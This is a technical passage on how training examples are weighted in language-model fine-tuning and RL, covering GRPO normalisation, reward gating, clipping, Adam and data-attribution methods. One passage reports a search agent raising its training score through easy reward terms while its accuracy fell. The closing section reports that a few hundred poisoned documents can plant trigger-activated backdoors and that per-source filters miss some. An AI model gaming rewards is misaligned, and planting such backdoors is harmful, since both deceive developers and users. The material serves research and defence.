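A practitioner who cares more about correctness than length might give length a smaller weight. Liu, Dong and colleagues tried this with the 7-billion-parameter model. Reducing the weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of over-long AIME responses by at most 1.3 percentage points, and only a weight of 0.25 had a clear effect. They explain that the length reward is much easier to earn, so the model maximises it first.

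In GRPO, the length reward's weight also has no effect when every response to a prompt is wrong. Only the length reward varies among those responses, so its weight multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of the advantage formula and cancels out. A weight of 0.25 therefore produces the same advantages as a weight of 1.

A threshold works better. In its general form, reward k counts only if another reward l reaches a level t:

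r′ₖ = rₖ if rₗ ≥ t, and 0 otherwise

Liu, Dong and colleagues gave the length reward only to correct answers. This raised accuracy on AIME from 50.2% to 53.3% with GRPO and from 53.1% to 57.7% with GDPO. Only the GDPO result was above the model's 55.4% accuracy before training. The share of over-long responses also rose, to 29.2% and 12.3% respectively, because the model no longer earned anything for short wrong answers. Under this rule, changing the weight on length had a steady, predictable effect.

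Verma describes a search agent trained without such a condition. Its reward was a weighted sum of answer accuracy, support from the retrieved text, and penalties for excess searches, repeated searches and malformed commands. Between steps 500 and 1,000, the agent raised its training score to about 0.50 by collecting the easier rewards, while its share of exactly correct answers on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

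Verma replaced the sum with a smooth gate:

R = F + F · σ(F) · (all the other terms)

where F measures the overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one, from 0 to 1. The multiplier F · σ(F) is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 at F = 0.5 and 0.73 at F = 1. Verma reports that a version without the gate kept training but did worse. The exact size of the benefit is uncertain, because he also says that two evaluations of the same final agent gave averages of 30.8% and 23.1%.

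If almost every answer is wrong, a gate keeps the other rewards from helping the model improve, so Verma recommends starting with supervised training or partial credit. This particular gate also removes the penalties from wrong answers, so an agent that is going to fail isn't penalized for searching a hundred times.

If a rubric adds up ten one-point criteria, a response that fails one gets 9 points whether the failure is a spelling mistake or a dangerous instruction. Criteria that every acceptable response must meet should therefore be applied as a threshold, with the sum used for criteria that can make up for one another.

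### Dividing by the standard deviation

Dividing by the standard deviation in GRPO also changes how much each prompt counts. The table shows the advantages for prompts with eight responses, where a correct answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. The standard deviation is calculated with G, the number of responses per prompt, in the denominator.

| Correct responses | With division: correct, wrong | Without division: correct, wrong |
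|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 2.65, −0.38 | 0.875, −0.125 |
| 4 of 8 | 1.00, −1.00 | 0.500, −0.500 |
| 7 of 8 | 0.38, −2.65 | 0.125, −0.875 |

If the policy solves a prompt with probability p, the standard deviation of the reward is √(p(1 − p)). In a large group, the average policy gradient without division is ∇p, the direction that raises the success rate fastest. With division, it is

∇p / √(p(1 − p))

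The denominator is largest at p = 0.5 and shrinks towards both ends. Dividing by it therefore gives a prompt with a success rate of 1 in 8 1.5 times the weight of a prompt that the policy solves half the time. The factor rises to 2.1 at 1 in 16 and 4.0 at 1 in 64. Very easy prompts get the same extra weight, so the factor is also 4.0 for a prompt solved 63 times out of 64.

These prompts still don't dominate the update. The absolute values of the eight advantages sum to 5.3 for the hard prompt, which has one correct response, and 8 for the medium prompt, which has four. Without the division, the totals are 1.75 and 4. The division therefore raises the hard prompt's total from 44% to 66% of the medium prompt's.

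The extra weight is useful if rare successes contain good reasoning, but some are lucky guesses. If the only correct response out of 64 is a lucky guess, its advantage is still 7.9. *Tricks or Traps?* removed many true-or-false questions from its training data because models often got them right with faulty reasoning.

Reward model scores can cause a worse problem when they are nearly equal but not identical. Four responses with scores of 2.00, 2.00, 2.01 and 2.01 have advantages of −1, −1, 1 and 1, the same as four responses with scores of −3, −3, 3 and 3. Dividing by the standard deviation turns a difference that is probably noise into a full-sized update.

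### What happens without the division

The Dr. GRPO experiments can't isolate the effect of this division, because they also removed the division by response length.

*Tricks or Traps?* separately tested the division by the standard deviation. On easy problems, the model soon answered nearly everything correctly, so the rewards were almost constant and their standard deviation was very small. Dividing by it made the gradients too large, and removing the division made training more stable and the model more accurate. On hard problems, the rewards remained varied, and the division made little difference. The experiment used the mean and standard deviation of the whole batch, so it is only indirect evidence about GRPO's division within each group.

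A second experiment, more useful for choosing a rule, always subtracted the group's mean and compared dividing by the group's standard deviation with dividing by the batch's. The batch version was clearly better for base models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. A batch-wide divisor is the same for every prompt, so it controls the size of the updates without giving extra weight to very easy and very hard prompts. *Tricks or Traps?* combined the batch-wide divisor with a token-level loss and found that this simple method did better than GRPO and DAPO.

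Removing the division by the standard deviation can also cause problems when there are several rewards. In the tool-use test, Liu, Dong and colleagues trained with GRPO without this division, and an average of 0% of outputs were correctly formatted over five runs, compared with 76.3% for ordinary GRPO. Average accuracy was 29.3%, slightly lower than with the division. A likely cause is the narrow range of the format reward. When all the responses to a prompt are equally correct and differ only in format, the division scales their rewards up to a standard deviation of 1. Without it, groups whose responses differ in correctness have much more influence on the update, because the correctness reward has a range six times as wide.

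Many recent algorithms keep the division. All nine methods that *ARLArena* compares either use GRPO's advantage directly or build on it. One of them, GiGPO, adds a second advantage that compares actions an agent took in the same situation. *ARLArena* finds that including this kind of information improves stability and performance in tasks with many steps.

For a single yes-or-no reward, the best-supported choice is to subtract the group mean and divide by the batch standard deviation. Rewards on different scales need to be put on a common scale before they are combined. Dividing by the standard deviation may be doing harm if gradients grow as the rewards become more uniform, or if most of the update comes from prompts with only one correct or only one wrong response.

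### Average reward and the best of k responses

All the rules so far treat each response as an answer that a user might see. Some systems instead generate k responses and use a checker to pick the best, as when a program runs several attempts at a piece of code and keeps one that passes the tests. The right objective is then the probability that at least one response is correct, which is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

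if the attempts are independent. Its gradient is k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ ∇p. The table shows how strongly each objective multiplies ∇p for a single prompt.

| Success rate p | Average reward | GRPO with division | Best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 10.0 | 7.5 |
| 10% | 1 | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| 50% | 1 | 2.0 | 0.06 |
| 90% | 1 | 3.3 | under 0.000001 |

GRPO divides by the standard deviation of a prompt's rewards, which gives more weight to very easy and very hard prompts, while the best-of-8 objective gives more weight only to hard ones. When a single attempt succeeds 50% of the time, at least one of eight attempts succeeds 99.6% of the time, so raising the success rate further barely improves the best-of-8 objective.

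Maximising average reward can favour a different policy from maximising the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds. Suppose method A solves 60% of the problems, method B solves the other 40%, and the model can't distinguish the two types. Always using A gives the best average reward, 60%, while choosing between A and B with equal probability on each attempt gives 50%. With eight attempts per problem, always using A still solves 60% of the problems, but choosing at random solves 99.6%. Maximising average reward therefore favours always using A, which removes the variety that makes repeated attempts useful.

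To train for the best of k, a response can get credit for how much it raises the maximum of a set of k. In a group of G responses, a correct response makes the difference only if the k − 1 others in its set are all wrong. If the group contains W wrong responses, the probability of drawing such a set is

C(W, k − 1) / C(G − 1, k − 1)

where C(n, m) is the number of ways to choose m items from n. Wrong responses get zero. With eight responses and k = 4, a single correct response has a credit of 1. If four responses are correct, each has a credit of 0.11, and if six are correct, each has none.

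The group-weighting experiments by Panaganti and colleagues fit this pattern. They raised the share of problems solved within eight attempts. If attempts are independent, most of the extra weight went to problems with a success rate of about 11% to 25% per attempt. The best-of-8 objective multiplies the gradient by 3.6 at the low end of that range and by 1.1 at the high end. The match is only suggestive, because their method did not optimise that objective directly.

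The best-of-k objective is also noisy on the problems it weights most heavily. At a success rate of 1%, only 8% of groups of eight contain a correct response, and the others contribute nothing. Single-attempt accuracy is also worth tracking, because it can fall while the best-of-k score rises, and users who get only one answer will notice.

This objective is safest with a reliable checker, such as a set of tests or a known answer. If a reward model scores the responses instead, the credit goes to the highest-scoring one, which may be the one the model overrates most. In the ensemble experiments by Coste and colleagues, even the mean of five reward models was overoptimised when the models were trained on noisy labels and used to choose among thousands of responses.

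## Checking which examples drive the trained model

The rules described so far set how much each example should count. Its actual effect on the trained model also depends on the size of its gradient, the optimiser, the rest of the data and any bugs in the code, so practitioners have to measure it. The quickest checks take seconds and are done before training, while the slowest require retraining the model.

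### Before training

Very uneven weights leave only a few examples that matter. The effective sample size measures this:

n_eff = (Σᵢ wᵢ)² / Σᵢ wᵢ²

The effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares. With equal weights, it is the number of examples. Suppose 10 of 1,000 examples have a weight of 100 and the rest have a weight of 1. The weights add up to 1,990 and their squares to 100,990, so the effective sample size is about 39. If all the examples are equally noisy, a weighted average over the 1,000 is about as noisy as a plain average over 39.

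The problem is worse within mini-batches. About 72% of random batches of 32 contain none of the ten heavy examples, so their effective size is 32. A batch with one of them has an effective size of 1.7, because that example has 76% of the weight.

In reinforcement learning, the formula has to use the absolute values of the advantages. A group of eight responses has an effective size of 8 if four are correct and 3.5 if one is.

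A low value shows that training relies on a few examples, but not whether those examples are right. Ten expert answers give the same value as ten typing errors with the same weights. The formula also counts near-copies as separate examples and ignores the length of each example's gradient. Multiplying each weight by that length accounts for gradient differences, but not for near-copies. For example, the data 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10 have equal weights, so the original formula gives 5. At θ = 2, their gradients have lengths 4, 4, 4, 4 and 16, so the corrected formula gives 3.2.

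The next step is to check that the code applies the weights correctly. With dropout off, a practitioner can compute the gradient for one batch twice, first on the whole batch and then accumulated over several micro-batches with very different token counts. The two gradients should agree apart from rounding. A larger difference points to the gradient-accumulation error, which does not appear when the counts are equal, or to a loss whose weights depend on which examples share a micro-batch, such as the tilted loss.

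Code that consistently applies the wrong rule also passes this test. The derivative of the final loss with respect to each token's loss equals that token's weight, so it shows which rule the code applies. For two responses of 100 and 1,000 tokens, token-mean gives every token a weight of 1/1,100, while response-mean gives 1/200 to each token in the short response and 1/2,000 to each token in the long one.

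### Losses and gradients by group

The average loss can fall while part of the data gets worse. If the loss on 95% of the examples falls from 1.00 to 0.90 and the loss on the other 5% rises from 1.00 to 2.00, the average still falls to 0.955. Logging the loss separately by group, response length and source reveals this while there is time to stop the run. The logs should include held-out examples, because a group the model has memorised has a low training loss. Some groups are harder to predict than others, as poetry is compared with legal boilerplate, so changes in each group's loss over time are more informative than differences between groups.

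A group's loss doesn't show how much the group contributes to the updates. If G_g is the sum of the weighted gradients from group g, and G is the sum over all groups, the group's share is

share_g = (G_g · G) / ‖G‖²

The shares add up to 100%. Suppose a model has two parameters, and group A contributes a gradient of (3, 0) while group B contributes (−1, 1). The total is (2, 1), so A's share is 120% and B's is −20%. The negative share means a small step of gradient descent will raise B's loss. Comparing only the lengths of the two gradients would miss this and suggest that B had almost half as much influence as A.

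Each group needs its own backward pass, so it makes sense to measure the shares only every few hundred steps. The shares from a single batch are noisy, and they describe the gradient before clipping and the optimiser change it.

### How clipping and Adam change the weights

Many training programs shorten the batch gradient g when its length exceeds a threshold c:

g′ = g · min(1, c/‖g‖)

This clipping prevents one batch from causing a huge step, but it reduces the weight of every example in the batch. Suppose the ten heavy examples are spread among batches of 32, and every example's gradient, before weighting, has length 1 and points in the same direction. An ordinary batch has an average gradient of length 1, while a batch with one heavy example has an average gradient of length 131/32, or about 4.1. With a threshold of 1, clipping multiplies the second gradient by 0.24. This reduces the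 heavy example's weight from 100 to 24 and the weight of each of the other 31 examples from 1 to 0.24.

Clipping therefore unintentionally reduces the influence of high-loss examples, and it affects rare, correct examples as much as wrong ones. This doesn't necessarily harm the model. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small language models on web text and arithmetic. A model trained with clipping solved 193 of 200 held-out problems, compared with 189 for the reference model.

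You can see how clipping affects the weights by logging the length of the gradient before clipping, the share of batches above the threshold, and the groups in those batches. If nearly every batch is above the threshold, nearly all the gradients have the same length after clipping, so a batch with large gradients counts no more than most others.

Adam, a widely used optimiser for language models, also rescales the gradient. For each parameter it keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of its square:

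m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

θ ← θ − η · m / (√v + ε)

Here η is the learning rate, β₁ and β₂ set how quickly the averages change, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Multiplying every loss by 10 multiplies both m and √v by 10, so the step hardly changes. Relative weights still matter because g is already the weighted sum when Adam receives it. Raising the weight of a whole dataset therefore does almost nothing unless the model also trains on other data whose weight stays the same.

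The cancellation works only if the factor is constant. If a single batch has ten times the usual gradient, v adjusts only partly. After the division, the gradient is still about 9.5 times its usual size with β₂ = 0.999, and 4.1 times with β₂ = 0.95. A constant factor can also matter through clipping, which comes before Adam. For example, doubling every loss raises a gradient's length from 0.8 to 1.6, and clipping at a threshold of 1 then shortens it.

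Adam can also give rare examples more influence. Suppose a parameter gets a gradient from only one group of examples, always with the same size and sign, and the group appears in a fraction f of batches. Then √v is about √f times the size of that gradient, and the average step is proportional to f/√f = √f. For a group in 1% of batches, the parameter moves a tenth as far as it would if the group were in every batch, compared with a hundredth as far under plain gradient descent.

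### Retraining without a subset

Testing the trained model on each group separately shows failures that the average hides. These tests cover only the groups that somebody thought to define, and they don't show which training examples caused a failure.

The most direct way to find the cause is to remove the suspect examples and train again. Wang and colleagues did this and confirmed that a small class of training pairs had caused most of their reward model's safety regression. The comparison also needs runs that remove the same number of random examples, because training on less data changes the model too. Both kinds of run need several random seeds.

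Lee and colleagues ran this kind of test on a 152-million-parameter model that had just begun to solve two-step arithmetic problems. Its data was half web text and half arithmetic in four formats. In each run, they removed 3,200 of the 25,600 blocks of text and trained on the rest for eight passes. The table shows the number of held-out problems solved, averaged over three seeds.

| Blocks removed | Problems solved, out of 200 |
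|---|---|
| Random | 148 |
| Worked examples | 0 |
| Single arithmetic facts | 126 |
| Code | 139 |
| Explanations in words | 144 |
| Web text | 163 |

Removing any subset gives everything else a larger share. Removing the web text raised the share of arithmetic from 50.0% to 57.1%, which could explain the gain even if the web text was harmless. The worked examples also had the same format as the test problems, so the model trained without them may have missed practice with the format as well as with the arithmetic.

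A removal test can also point to harmless data. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a language model on 5,000 examples with a hidden association between a name and answering in German. The model never answered in German when trained on these examples alone. After they added 100,000 clean examples of the same kind, it answered in German on 72% of prompts containing the name and on no others.

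Removing either set would therefore remove the behaviour, and testing the 5,000 examples alone would suggest they were safe. The proposed explanation is that the name and the task always occur together in the 5,000 examples, so those examples don't establish whether the German trait goes with the name or the task. Clean examples of the same task without the name resolve the ambiguity.

### Estimating influence without retraining

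Retraining for every suspect subset costs too much, so researchers try to predict the result. Let f(w) be a measurement of the trained model, such as its loss on one test question, as a function of the example weights. The influence of example i is the derivative ∂f/∂wᵢ. If all the weights are 1, removing a set S should change the measurement by about

−Σ_{i in S} ∂f/∂wᵢ

With squared loss, the data 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10 give θ = 2. If f is θ itself, the influence of the 10 is (10 − 2)/5 = 1.6, so the predicted θ without it is 0.4, while the true value is 0. Without one of the zeros, the predicted θ is 2.4 and the true value is 2.5. The estimate assumes that the effect is proportional to the change in weight, so it is less accurate for examples with a large effect.

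In a neural network, the difficult part is computing the derivative. The classical influence function is

∂f/∂wᵢ = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ(θ)

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. This formula assumes that training has reached the minimum of a bowl-shaped loss, which isn't true of language models, and H is far too large to compute in full. TRAK, a cheaper method, treats the network as approximately linear around its trained parameters and compresses each example's gradient with a random projection. The most exact method comes from Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, who apply the chain rule backwards through every training step.

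To test an estimate, researchers remove random subsets of the training data, retrain without each one, and calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes. A value of 1 means the predicted ranking is perfect, and 0 means it is no better than chance. *Better Hessians Matter* (2025) describes repeating each retraining to average out random variation. Ilyas and Engstrom instead fix the initial parameters and the order of the data, so their predictions apply to one specific training run.

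| Training run | Estimate | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier on CIFAR-10 | Earlier methods, including TRAK | 0.25 |
| Image classifier on CIFAR-10 | MAGIC | 0.96 |
| Gemma 2B, instruction data | Earlier methods | About 0 |
| Gemma 2B, instruction data | MAGIC | 0.97 |
| 86-million-parameter model, full run | MAGIC with limited growth | 0.17 to 0.22 |
| 152-million-parameter model, 100 steps | MAGIC | 0.86 to 0.99 |

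The first four results come from Ilyas and Engstrom, who removed a random 1% of the data each time, and the last two come from Lee and colleagues. In the full run of 30,518 steps, the derivative grew by 0.4–0.5% with each step backwards. That compounds to a factor of at least 10⁵³, more than a 32-bit number can hold, and 44.7% of the scores were not finite. Limiting the growth made every score finite but did not make the scores accurate. With only 12 subsets per run, the correlations were too weak to distinguish from chance.

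MAGIC requires smooth training, meaning that a small change in the weights must not change the derivative abruptly. Many standard training routines don't meet this condition. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that a smooth substitute is often possible, but when Lee and colleagues tried stronger damping in the optimiser, the model failed to solve any of the 200 problems. The 100-step estimates are reliable but cover only a small part of training. A simpler estimate, the product of gradients at a single checkpoint, had a correlation near zero even over these short stretches.

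The scores also don't transfer between runs. When Lee and colleagues changed the seed, batch size or optimiser, the new ranking of the same text blocks was almost uncorrelated with the old one (−0.01 to 0.09). Patterns across types of data did recur. Worked examples and arithmetic facts made up 2.1 to 2.6 times their normal share of both the most helpful 5% of blocks and the most harmful 5%. Such patterns are therefore a better guide to the next run than a list of the most influential examples.

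MAGIC is also limited by the computation it requires. It needs a separate pass back through training for each test question, and each pass takes roughly as much computation as training itself. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of passes by measuring combinations of questions and estimating the individual scores from them. They tested this on an image classifier and a language model with 92 million parameters, which is small by current standards.

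Estimates that use less compute have known weaknesses. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) identifies the treatment of AdamW, a common version of Adam, as a major source of error, along with the learning rate and the length of training. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) finds that redundant text lowers accuracy. If ten documents state the same fact, removing one changes little, so each has a low influence even if the ten together are decisive. The paper also notes that results differ across benchmarks on whether gradient methods beat BM25, which simply matches words.

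Even a rough estimate can help choose candidates for a removal test. Driss and colleagues compared their learned weights with a set of selection methods, and TRAK was the best of those methods. Removing pairs by TRAK's scores gave a lower test loss than training on all pairs with equal weight.

### A few hundred poisoned documents

Influence estimates need a test question on which the behaviour appears. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger, so ordinary tests can miss it. An attacker can create one by poisoning the training data, which means adding documents that link the trigger to the behaviour.

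*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports how many poisoned documents it takes to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and about 20 tokens of text per parameter, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data.

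The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but 100 were not enough. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Halving or doubling the clean data for the two smaller sizes made little difference. In fine-tuning, the number of poisoned examples also mattered much more than their share of the data, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

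A share this small can be enough because the clean documents do little to counteract it. Each document's weight in the average loss, 1/N, shrinks as the dataset grows, but a model that reads a larger dataset once also takes more steps. With the same batch size and learning rate, each document changes the parameters about as much as before, and the extra documents undo that change only if their gradients oppose it.

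As with the prompt that had two different answers, only the examples that contain a phrase determine what the model learns to predict after it. If a phrase appears only in 250 poisoned documents, those documents have all the weight, whether the dataset contains a million documents or a hundred million. If 750 ordinary documents also contained the phrase, the poisoned share would fall to 25%. The model still needs enough updates to learn the association, which fits the failure with 100 documents. Adam's larger steps for rarely used parameters may also contribute, though the experiments didn't test this.

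The study tested only simple behaviours, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more complex behaviours, such as bypassing safety guardrails. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data weakened a backdoor, but they didn't test whether backdoors from pretraining survive realistic safety training.

In later work, Clarke and colleagues also found that a backdoor requires a minimum number of poisoned examples, but their clean examples strengthened the backdoor instead of leaving it unchanged. With a fixed total of 30,000 examples, the effect was strongest when 30% were poisoned and absent when all of them were. So when the clean data closely resembles the poisoned data, neither the number nor the share of poisoned examples is enough to predict the result.

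The share does matter for general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a larger fraction of the training text and measured how much worse the model became at predicting clean text. The relative damage followed approximately

Δ ≈ C·εᵃ

where ε is the share of corrupted data, and C and a depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. Corruption spread through ordinary text competes with clean examples almost everywhere, whereas a rare trigger meets little competition.

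Most of the checks described here would miss a rare trigger. The poisoned documents barely change the effective sample size or the average loss of a large source, and test results look normal unless a test prompt contains the trigger. Souly and colleagues suggest filtering the data before training and trying to elicit hidden behaviour afterwards. Clarke and colleagues found that examples that have no effect alone can create a backdoor in the full mixture, so filters that test each source separately can miss them.
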